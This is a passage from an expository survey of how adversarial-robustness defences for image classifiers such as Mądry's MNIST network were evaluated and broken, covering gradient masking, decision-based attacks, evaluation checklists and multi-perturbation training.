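| The same with estimated gradients | 88% | 3.4 | 37% | 1.1 |
| DeepFool | 91% | 9.0 | 18% | 1.2 |
| Transfer attacks | 94% | 3.7 | 14% | 1.1 |
| Pointwise Attack | 71% | 1.9 | 91% | 3.4 |
| Boundary Attack | 37% | 1.4 | 21% | 1.2 |
| All L2 attacks, best per image | 35% | 1.4 | 8% | 1.1 |

On the undefended network, the iterative gradient attack did better than any other attack in the table. On Mądry's network, it left 88% of images correctly classified, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, left 37%. Three months earlier, Athalye and colleagues had listed a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking. Schott and colleagues found a median L2 distance of 1.4 and pointed out that the original L2 test had implied one above 5. The Pointwise Attack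 also fooled the defended network more often than the undefended one, which suggests that L∞ training had made the defended network more sensitive to large changes in a few pixels.

The next table gives the accuracy that remains under all attacks combined, for each distance. Two of the networks turn every pixel fully black or white before classifying the digit. The last two rows show Schott and colleagues' own "analysis by synthesis" (ABS) models, which learn a separate generative model for each digit and choose the digit whose model best explains the image.

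| Network | L2, 1.5 | L∞, 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Undefended, black-and-white input | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Mądry's network | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, black-and-white input | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Schott and colleagues concluded that Mądry's training "overfits" to L∞, because the network could be fooled by L2 and L0 changes as small as those that fool an undefended network. Their L0 results support a stronger claim, that Mądry's network was easier to fool than the undefended one. The median number of pixels that had to be changed was 4, compared with 9 for the undefended network, and with twelve pixels changed, Mądry's network was wrong on every image. In Goodfellow's comparison, the most similar pair of different digits still differed in 63 pixels, so changing four will rarely turn one digit into another, and the objection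 to Sharma and Chen's heavily altered images has little force here.

The L2 figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Madry's network was still more accurate than the undefended one, at 35% compared with 8%. Perfect accuracy is impossible at an L2 distance of 1.5, because the midpoint between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 is only about 1.4 from each. But such close pairs are rare, so they can explain little of the fall to 35%.

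The ABS results need more caution. These models run an internal search for each image. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this makes gradients impossible to compute and might give the models an unfair advantage, so they designed an extra attack for these models. They also derived a guaranteed L2 distance, which averaged 0.69 for the ABS model, while the attacks found errors at a median of 2.3. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two. The model with the best L2 score also had only 8% accuracy at L∞ 0.3, so a tester who used L2 alone would have overrated it too.

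### How the Boundary and Pointwise attacks work

In full, the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues works in these steps:

1. Choose every pixel at random, and repeat until the network gives the resulting noise a label other than the correct one.
2. Draw a random direction and take a small step sideways, so that the new image is as far from the original digit as before.
3. Submit the new image. If the network now labels it correctly, discard it and draw another direction.
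4. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original digit and submit the image again. Keep it if the label stays wrong.
5. Adjust both step sizes. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, make them shorter; otherwise, make them longer. Shorten the steps towards the original if they fail too often.
6. Stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

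The target success rate is one half because, if the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat at the scale of the step, about half of all random directions lead to the wrong side. A rate far below this means the step is too long for the boundary to look flat.

Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise Attack for L0. It first adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the network misclassifies the image. Then it restores each altered pixel to its original value if the label stays wrong without that change. It repeats this pass until restoring any one of the remaining pixels would correct the label. A different, smaller set of pixels might also cause an error, so the result is an upper bound on the minimum number of pixels.

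### Moving the limit from 0.3 to 0.35

Schott and colleagues confirmed the original L∞ score, measuring 88% accuracy at a limit of 0.3. But the network's median L∞ distance was 0.34, so its accuracy drops to 50% when the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.34. The black-and-white ABS model had only 77% accuracy at 0.3, but its median was 0.44, so it is more accurate than Mądry's network at a limit of 0.35.

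Mądry and colleagues trained their network at a limit of 0.3, and their own plots also show accuracy dropping sharply just beyond it. Accuracy at the training limit is a fair test of what they set out to do, but it gives little information about how the network behaves at nearby limits. The median does not depend on one chosen limit.

### Threshold filters in the first layer

Tramèr and Boneh explained both the sharp drop and the failure of the L2 gradient attacks by examining the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had already reported that only three of its 32 filters matter and that each has a single large weight. Such a filter responds to one pixel at a time and computes

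z = ReLU(α · (x − 0.3)) or z = ReLU(α · (x − 0.7)),

where x is the pixel's brightness, α is a positive constant, and ReLU(a) equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Most MNIST pixels are completely black, so they start well below both thresholds.

An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from x = 0 to at most 0.3, so the filter z = ReLU(x − 0.3) still outputs 0. The filter's robustness at this limit is real, because no attack can change its output for that pixel, with or without gradients.

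Under an L2 limit of 1.5, the attacker may turn the pixel white. Then x = 1 and z = 0.7, a strong signal that could help change the label. But the slope of z is 0 for every x below 0.3 and 1 above it, so at x = 0 the gradient doesn't reveal the effect of brightening the pixel. This is gradient masking, because a gradient attack that starts at the original image gets no direction towards the errors. The same happens under L1, which also allows large changes to individual pixels.

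Within the L∞ ball, an attacker can darken a white pixel only from 1 to 0.7, where the filter with threshold 0.3 is still active with a slope of 1. The filters therefore almost never switch on or off within the ball. The loss there is flat but smooth, and PGD can search it well.

Gradient attacks often spread their changes over many pixels, which weakens them further in L2. Raising one black pixel to the threshold of 0.3 uses 0.3² = 0.09 of the squared L2 limit of 1.5² = 2.25, so the attacker can bring at most 25 black pixels up to the threshold. If an attack divides its change evenly among 100 pixels, each rises by only 0.15 and every filter stays off. The Pointwise Attack avoids this by setting pixels directly to white, and the Boundary Attack by starting from noise in which many pixels are already above the threshold.

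In the real network, the remaining filters pass on a weak signal, so the gradient is not exactly zero. PGD follows this signal, which has no information about what happens above the threshold. Estimated gradients have the same problem unless the test change is large enough to move a pixel across the threshold. This may be why Schott and colleagues still measured 88% accuracy using estimated gradients.

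Tramèr and Boneh checked the explanation on networks they trained themselves, using 1,000 test images. Each cell gives the accuracy under a gradient attack, then under a decision-based attack. The gradient attacks are PGD for L∞ and L2, and a PGD variant for L1 that changes a chosen share of the pixels at each step. The decision-based attacks are a newer version of the Boundary Attack for L∞, the original Boundary Attack for L2, and the Pointwise Attack for L1.

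| Network | L∞, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% / 13.0% | 11.0% / 31.0% | 13.0% / 72.1% |
| Trained with L∞ PGD | 91.1% / 98.5% | 78.1% / 14.0% | 66.9% / 15.0% |
| Trained with L2 PGD | 0.4% / 78.5% | 74.7% / 81.7% | 70.4% / 89.7% |

The gradient attack is stronger in seven of the nine cells. The two exceptions are L2 and L1 on the L∞-trained network, where the thresholds should hide the errors. With all attacks combined, that network had 11.3% accuracy at an L2 distance of 2 and 12.1% at an L1 distance of 10, compared with 8.5% and 12.4% for the undefended network. Training against L∞ changes therefore added almost no robustness under the other two distances.

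A tester who relied on PGD would also have ranked the networks wrongly. Under L2 PGD, the L∞-trained network scored 78.1% and the L2-trained network scored 74.7%. Tramèr and Boneh found the L2-trained network's robustness genuine, at least against the attacks they tried.

Other researchers had suggested that gradient attacks fail under other distances because adversarial training makes the gradients much smaller. Tramèr and Boneh replied that this doesn't explain why the same attacks work so well on the same network inside the L∞ ball. Their own explanation, that the network thresholds its inputs, accounts for both facts. They also plotted the loss around sample images and found that it changed in steps, and that the decision-based attack succeeded in a direction perpendicular to the one PGD had taken.

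They called the charge of overfitting "somewhat unfair", because the network does what its designers trained it to do. That argument is reasonable for the L∞ claim, and whether an attack outside the stated limits counts as breaking a defence is a separate question. But the argument doesn't justify the L2 test in the 2017 paper, where PGD missed errors inside the limit it was testing.

The thresholds also don't explain all of the model's robustness. Mądry and colleagues tried to build them, and other features of the trained network, into a new network by hand. PGD fooled this network on every test image when it had no adversarial training. Schott and colleagues' network, which converts its input to black and white, did better, with 64% accuracy at L∞ 0.3, but that was 24 points below Mądry's.

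### Gradient attacks that find the missing errors

The failure in L2 came from particular gradient attacks and doesn't affect white-box testing in general. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on Mądry's network for much longer than usual, at an L2 limit of 3. They compared Mądry's network with an undefended network and one of their own, built so that a change to the image cannot move any class score by more than the L2 size of the change.

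| Maximum iterations | Undefended | Mądry's network | Qian and Wegman's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 7.6% | 20.1% |

Mądry's network looks the most robust of the three after 100 iterations, but by 10,000 it has fallen behind Qian and Wegman's, whose score has stopped changing. For one handwritten 0, the attack needed an L2 change of 4.4 to produce the label 5 after 1,000 iterations, but only 2.1 after 10,000. Qian and Wegman suspected that adversarial training provides little defence under L2 distance and only makes the errors harder to find. Their limit exceeds the distance of 2.83 between Goodfellow's 4 and 9, so part of the remaining error may be unavoidable. The size of the limit doesn't explain the fall from 91.7% to 7.6%, because only the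 number of iterations changed.

Unlike the MNIST model, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network was already down to 13.9% accuracy after 100 iterations at an L2 limit of 1.5, and it reached 9.0% after 10,000. This fits the threshold explanation, which depends on nearly all pixels being black or white. Colour photographs contain every level of brightness, so a threshold can't protect most of their pixels in the same way.

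Choosing a better starting point speeds up an attack more than searching for longer. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that follows the decision boundary, as the Boundary Attack does, but makes full use of gradients. It starts from the nearest image in the dataset that the network labels differently, and searches along the line to the original digit for the point where the label changes. There it uses the gradient to estimate the boundary's orientation. It then calculates the step that brings the image closest to the original while staying on the estimated boundary, within the valid brightness range and below a maximum step length. It repeats this process at each new point.

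In the one-pixel example, an attack of this kind can start from a white pixel, x = 1, where the filter's slope is 1, rather than from x = 0, where the slope is 0. On Mądry's MNIST network, the attack found errors at a median L2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Brendel and colleagues had tuned extensively. This is also lower than the 1.4 that Schott and colleagues had found for the same network, and close to their 1.1 for an undefended one. The new result therefore supports Schott and colleagues' claim that the two networks are about equally fragile in L2 better than their own figures of 35% and 8% did.

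The new attack was still far from the best result in L0. Its median for the same network was 0.071, or about 56 pixels if the values are fractions of the 784 pixels in each image, while the Pointwise Attack had needed four.

Brendel and colleagues also tested the network at an L∞ limit of 0.33, just above the filters' lower threshold, so an attack could push a black pixel past it. Accuracy was 60.1% under PGD and 49.1% under their new attack, a difference of 11 points. At a limit of 0.3, years of contest entries had lowered accuracy by less than two points more than PGD had.

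## The written rules for testing a defence

The people who re-tested defences in 2018 kept finding the same few mistakes and began to write rules to prevent them. Carlini (2018) drew up a list of these rules in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, based on his audit with Athalye and Wagner. In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a longer paper. Its nine authors included people who had designed defences, such as Mądry and Kurakin, and people who had broken them, such as Athalye.

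The most important demand in both documents is that testers try to defeat the specific defence they are testing. Carlini explains why with a toy cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. An attacker reads the message by moving the letters back. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails, but the new cipher is no harder to break. In the same way, a small change to a classifier can stop a fixed attack algorithm without removing any adversarial examples. Carlini adds that stopping such an attack was no longer worth reporting, because the defences in well over half of more than 200 papers already stopped attackers who used only existing algorithms.

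### The rules and the errors they catch

For each main rule, the table gives the error it is meant to catch and an earlier result that illustrates the error or the rule.

| Rule | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits | A claim that no experiment could refute | MagNet came with no distance limit |
| Attack the whole defence with a method adapted to it | A defence that stops only older attacks | Guided denoiser: 75% accuracy when the attack ignored it, 0% when PGD ran through it |
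| Run attacks that need no gradients | Gradient masking | PixelDefend: 75% before SPSA, about 10% after |
| Transfer examples from a similar model | Gradients that point the wrong way | Single-step Inception v3: 26.6% error white-box, 36.3% transferred |
| Double the iterations and see whether more attacks succeed | A search that stops too early | Mądry's MNIST network in L2: 91.7% after 100 iterations, 7.6% after a million |
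| Check that a larger limit gives more successes | A faulty attack | Gray-box adversarial training on CIFAR-100: 65.43% at 8/255, 67.41% at 16/255 |
| Combine the attacks image by image | Errors that only one attack finds | Mądry's MNIST network in L2: 37% under the best single attack, 35% under all |
| Release the code and the tested model | Flaws that the paper doesn't reveal | Logit pairing: the 27.9% model stayed private, so nobody could check it |

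Carlini and colleagues justify the rule on iterations by pointing out that hardly any realistic threat model would let an attacker compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. A defence that passes a 100-step test may therefore still fail against a realistic attacker. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, they found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

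Gradient-free attacks can also fail, and in 2019 they failed most often against randomised models, whose outputs change from query to query. For transfer attacks, the paper recommends a substitute model as close as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence, and examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

The per-image rule tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy. It also prevents unhelpful comparisons where defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another.

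Like the warning signs from the 2018 audit, these checks can expose a weak test but can't prove a test is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and note that Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, doesn't meet every item. They also write that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but their gradient-free and transfer rules exist because this often fails in practice.

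### Which attacks count as a break

The 2019 rules apply to attackers as well as defenders, since an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen's attack on Mądry's MNIST network as one that deliberately went outside the threat model, so it did not refute the L∞ claim. The EAD attack on MagNet does count as a break, because MagNet's designers had set no distance limit and the attack was oblivious to the defence, as they had assumed.

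In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already questioned whether claims about small distances deserve so much attention. They found that well over fifty papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by a small Lp distance. Many of these papers cited security as their motive. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

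"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives examples of real attackers whose constraints differ from staying close to an original image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable while evading an automatic copyright filter, but viewers won't mind if the picture is cropped or has a border. A spammer composes the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes less skill than designing a subtle sticker and works in any light.

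Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network mislabels 12.7% of unaltered test images, so this takes about eight attempts on average. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on such images.

Mądry's MNIST network fails under a different rule that requires only that the digit stay readable. One attack changed the background freely but left every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke untouched, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another drew a single random line across the image, without using the network's weights, and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. These changes are very large by any Lp measure, so the attacks don't measure robustness to small changes, but a filter for banned pictures would have to cope with changes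 like these.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, explains in his 2018 overview why researchers had adopted distance limits. Checking a model on arbitrary images would require a person to label each one. If an altered image is close enough to a labelled original, it can keep the original's label, and the test can run automatically. Ideally, the limit should be as large as possible without changing the true label, whether or not a person can see the alteration. Goodfellow had hoped that a method that solved this "toy game" would also work on images that are harder to label. Instead, the best defences came from training directly on the measure used in the test, and their robustness did not extend to other threat models.

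He also disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack. In his view, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. He suggested choosing a model by how often one expects attacks. If a defence costs D points of ordinary accuracy and gains G points under attack, it pays off once the share of attacked inputs exceeds

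p = D / (D + G).

For adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet, the threshold was 7.1%, based on a value of G from an attack of only ten steps. If a better attack reduced G to a tenth of that value, the threshold would rise to about 43%. A weak attack can therefore lead to the wrong decision even when the threat model is right.

The two positions overlap. Under the 2019 checklist, designers should justify any distance limit, and should model a realistic attacker if security is their motive. If they claim that a defence improves robustness in general, they should also test it on rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and random noise, without training on any of these. The rule about breaks determines whether a published claim is false, while Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the claim would matter to anyone if it were true. The claim for Mądry's MNIST network held up for years without settling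 that question. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) continues the criticism of distance limits, objecting that they apply the same rule to every image and every direction of change.

### How much the attacker should know

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object to the rule that nobody should publish a detector of adversarial images without showing that an attacker who knows all about it can't evade it. They consider this too strict, and perhaps impossible to satisfy when the attacker knows everything and the defender knows nothing about the attack. The rule also ignores false alarms, so a detector could meet it by flagging enough clean images to catch every attack.

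Miller and colleagues propose testing against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector, mainly because they consider this more realistic. They argue that an attacker can learn a good copy of a classifier by submitting images and recording the labels, but that a detector is harder to copy if the system never reveals that it has rejected an image. Full knowledge of the detector would then have to come from an insider, and organisations have other defences against insiders, such as limits on access to information.

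They add that a detector can be useful without being unbeatable. They cite a white-box test of a detector called ADA on CIFAR-10. At the attack strength that worked best, about 25% of the attacker's images both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often but were easier to detect.

The reason to assume a knowledgeable attacker is Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A detector's design is a poor secret because the defender would have to invent a new design if it leaked. Carlini and colleagues add that nobody should be able to extract a secret by querying the system. Fresh random numbers are an acceptable secret, so a white-box test can cover Miller and colleagues' suggestion of choosing a detector at random for each image. The attacker would know the possible detectors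 but not which one was chosen.

Miller and colleagues also write that nobody has shown that attacks on a substitute detector transfer to the real one at a high rate. Carlini and Wagner's gray-box attack on MagNet is a counterexample, at least for an attacker who knows the type of detector.

The 25% figure is also less reassuring if the attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who submitted ten images would have a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, chance of at least one success. Banning users after one rejected image would prevent this, and Gilmer and colleagues mention such a ban as a reason limited knowledge may be realistic on social media. A test of such a system should include the ban, since the security comes partly from it.

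Some people study robustness for reasons unrelated to real attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone with full access to the system who searches for it deliberately may find it. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether any real attacker would have that access.

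Later papers direct the same objection at peer review. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes defence papers that reviewers rejected because an adaptive attack might exist, though they named none. One reviewer suspected that a defence was "merely a clever version of gradient masking". The paper counts 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on adversarial inputs at two leading security conferences in 2023. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), which covers AI security in general, agrees that the bar is higher for defences. One new failure is often enough for an attack paper, while a defence has to survive attacks designed against it.

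A robustness claim covers every allowed attack, so one successful attack refutes it. Reviewers also have reason to be suspicious, because *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. But a designer can't answer a reviewer's suspicion unless the reviewer names an attack or a flaw.

### A test for the attack itself

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without disproving the theorem, and should likewise be able to reject an evaluation by showing that its attack is too weak, without breaking the defence.

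Their "binarization test" plants adversarial examples in a copy of the defended model and checks whether the original attack finds them. Carlini and colleagues had already advised trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. The 2022 test keeps the broken model as close as possible to the defended one. For each test image x and distance limit ε, it works as follows:

1. Draw random "inner" points at a distance of less than ξ·ε from x, where ξ is between 0 and 1, and add x itself. Draw random "boundary" points at a distance of exactly ε.
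2. Run all these points through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to give inner points the label 0 and boundary points the label 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from x, and record whether it finds an allowed image with the label 1.

Every boundary point is within the limit and has a different label from x, so an adversarial example exists. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try random guessing with about as many samples as the attack uses. If guessing does nearly as well, the test is too easy and can't distinguish a good attack from a bad one. Testers can make it harder by using more inner points or moving the decision boundary closer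 to the boundary points.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the attack must find planted examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this by luck, so in the inverted version it must find planted examples that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes account of the detector should pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all with L∞ limits. Eleven failed, including the evaluation of thermometer encoding. Nobody had yet broken two of the eleven defences, so these were the real trial of the method:

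| Defence | Test score of original attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum-based training (Sarkar et al.) | 0.04 | 60.15% | at most 1% |
| Detector (Yang et al.) | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | 99% | below 12% |

In the first case, the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 1.0. In the second case, the original attack did not account for the detector.

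The result of eleven out of thirteen shows that the test usually detects a weak attack. It doesn't estimate how many published evaluations are bad, because other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defences before the test. In one of the two cases the test missed, the attack worked but aimed away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the planted model never makes mistakes on unaltered images. In the other case, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy.

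A failed test doesn't prove that a defence is weak, either. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, though they were strong enough to refute the published figures. Even better attacks probably exist. The test also requires a last layer that testers can replace, so it is difficult or impossible to apply to some designs, such as the ABS models that Schott and colleagues built for MNIST.

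### What work since 2024 adds

The 2019 checklist is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it as the reason for testing with AutoAttack. Most newer advice is about how researchers can break the old rules by accident.

One mistake is to trust a library's version of an attack without checking it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) explains how the AttackBench benchmark scores attacks. Every attack had the same query budget. For each network, the benchmark combined the best results of all attacks into one curve of accuracy against distance, then scored each attack by how close its own curve came. An attack that scores 100% matches the combined curve, but may still miss some of the network's errors. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9%, while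 another library's version scored 26%. Gaps like this often came from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Cinà and colleagues therefore advise testers to audit an attack's code before relying on it.

An evaluation can also break the rule to attack the whole defence by accident. Some recent defences "purify" an image by taking gradient steps before classifying it. An attacker must differentiate through those steps, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. If the software treats the inner gradient as a constant, the attack doesn't account for how the purification responds to changes in the image. *TARO* (2026) found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a defence from 2025. With the full gradient, the accuracy of CLIPure's two versions fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%. The error resembles the one in the guided denoiser's evaluation eight years earlier,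 except that here the attack included the defence but omitted part of its gradient. *TARO*, which presents its own purification defence, says the result doesn't discredit purification in general.

Testers have often used approximate gradients for defences that purify an image in many steps, because storing every step takes too much memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) avoids this by recomputing each step when the backward pass reaches it, which gives the exact gradient but takes more computation. It also lists settings that papers should report because they change the score: how many times the defence purifies each image, how many adversarial candidates the attack produces, and whether the tester keeps the last candidate or the one with the highest loss.

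*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a defence whose gradients look meaningful to people and found very little robustness. It warns that adaptive evaluations can also contain bugs, and that an appealing explanation of why a defence should work cannot replace testing it with an attack.

The recent position papers leave the disputes over scope and attacker knowledge open. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about language models. It describes robustness to small Lp changes as necessary but not sufficient, and as largely unsolved even for image classifiers. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing robustness certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker can use a certificate to rule out places to search. This helps against outsiders, but an attacker with the full model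 can compute the certificates anyway.

The rule about releasing code has been hard to follow. In their 2018 audit, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. *AutoAdvExBench* tried to collect working defences from published papers, but most of the code did not run properly even after a few hours of manual effort, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. It ended up with 51 implementations from 46 of the 1,652 papers that had looked relevant.

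## Training one model against several kinds of change

If a classifier trained against L∞ changes fails under L1 changes or rotations, its designer can add those changes to the training. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their jointly trained models withstood the combined attacks better than any model trained against one kind of change, but on each kind alone they did worse than the model trained against it. Tramèr and Boneh also described an artificial task in which no classifier can withstand both L∞ and L1 changes.

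### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

The task has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁, …, x_d are independent and normally distributed, with mean ηy and variance 1.

The number η is small, a constant divided by √d. One weak feature is therefore almost useless for guessing the label, but the sum of thousands of them predicts it well.

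Theorem 1 concerns an attacker who may make either an L∞ change of up to 2η or an L1 change of up to 2. No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks. A classifier that always predicts +1 already reaches 50% under both. Union accuracy is never higher than the average, so it is also at most 50%.

The proof needs only one change of each kind. The L∞ change subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, the mean for the opposite label. The L1 change reverses the strong feature by replacing x₀ with −x₀. Inputs whose strong feature follows the pattern for +1 and whose weak features follow the pattern for −1 could therefore be +1 inputs after the L∞ change or −1 inputs after the L1 change. The features have the same distribution in both cases, so any label that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

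Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse combination. Then

accuracy under the L∞ change = ½ · (1 + p − q),

accuracy under the L1 change = ½ · (1 + q − p).

The two always add up to 1. An attacker who chooses the worst allowed change for each input can only lower them.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02, and the strong feature is correct 95% of the time. The limits are then 0.04 for L∞ and 2 for L1. Two simple classifiers score as follows:

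| Classifier | No attack | L∞ change of 0.04 | L1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |

When the label is +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so it is positive 97.7% of the time. Lowering every weak feature by 0.04 reduces the mean of the sum by 400, to −200, while an L1 change of 2 reduces the sum by at most 2. A change of 0.04 can't flip the sign of the strong feature, but an L1 change of 2 can turn it from +1 to −1.

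Each of these two changes far exceeds the limit set for the other. The L∞ change has an L1 size of 400, 200 times the L1 limit, and the L1 change alters a single number by 50 times the L∞ limit.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts, which they modelled as moving the strong feature to one of N positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49. In a numerical example, one classifier kept over 90% accuracy under the L∞ attack and another did equally well under the shifts, but no single classifier could average more than about 57.5% across the two.

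In the artificial task, the changes destroy the evidence for the label, so even a perfect observer would have to guess. But people can still recognize a cat in a photograph after a faint haze or changes to a few pixels, so the images themselves don't rule out a classifier that withstands both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such simple distributions don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the features in the artificial task. If so, the trade-off comes from these networks and their training, and a better method might avoid it.

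### Training on the worst change for each image

For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh ran one attack for every kind of change. They then trained either on all the resulting images (the "average" strategy) or only on the one with the highest loss (the "max" strategy). Both strategies require more computation for each added kind of change.

For L1, they used their PGD variant that changes a chosen share of the pixel values at each step. Ordinary PGD changes only one per step, which was too slow. When they kept the share fixed during training, the model overfitted to it and did not become robust to L1 changes in general, so they chose the share at random for each attack.

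The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The limits are 4/255 for L∞, half the usual value, and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1.

| Trained against | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average strategy | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max strategy | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Testing with only L∞ attacks would have put the L∞-trained model's accuracy at 71.0%, but its union accuracy was 16.4%. When the second attack was a rotation of up to 30° with a shift of up to three pixels, its union accuracy was 8.7%.

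The max strategy raised the union accuracy with L1 from 16.4% to 61.1%. Tramèr and Boneh compared this with a best possible score of 66.2%, the lower of the two specialised models' scores. A single model would reach that score if it matched each specialised model on the distance that model was trained for, and if its errors under the two attacks fell on the same images. By this measure, joint training removed most of the scope failure. But much of the improvement didn't require joint training, since the model trained on L1 alone already had a union accuracy of 53.1%.

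Both jointly trained models reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they fell short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the models memorised more because they couldn't learn features that withstand both attacks. Their explanation fits the theorem, but a shortage of training data could produce the same pattern.

For L∞ changes and rotations together, the max strategy scored 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on MNIST, where the best possible score was 91.4%.

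### Gradient masking returns on MNIST

Training on three distances at once went much worse on MNIST. Separate models kept 91.1% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.3, 71.8% at an L2 limit of 2, and 78.5% at an L1 limit of 10. Once the test included gradient-free attacks, the jointly trained models had union accuracies of 49.9% with the average strategy and 52.4% with the max strategy.

The max model looked more robust when it was tested only with gradient attacks. Its L2 accuracy was 75.7% under PGD and 71.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. The network had learned the same threshold filters as Mądry's, which resist L∞ changes and hide L1 and L2 errors from gradient attacks. The L1 and L2 attacks used in training also followed gradients, so the filters reduced the training loss without removing the errors. Training had failed in the same way for the single-step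 models of 2017, but here the L1 and L2 attacks took 100 steps, which contradicts the earlier belief that training against a strong gradient attack prevents masking.

The model trained on L2 alone had not learned the filters, although they would have lowered its training loss. The solution it learned instead was much more robust to other attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proposed training on gradient-free attacks or extending certificates to several distances, and acknowledged that both could require a lot of computation.

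### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

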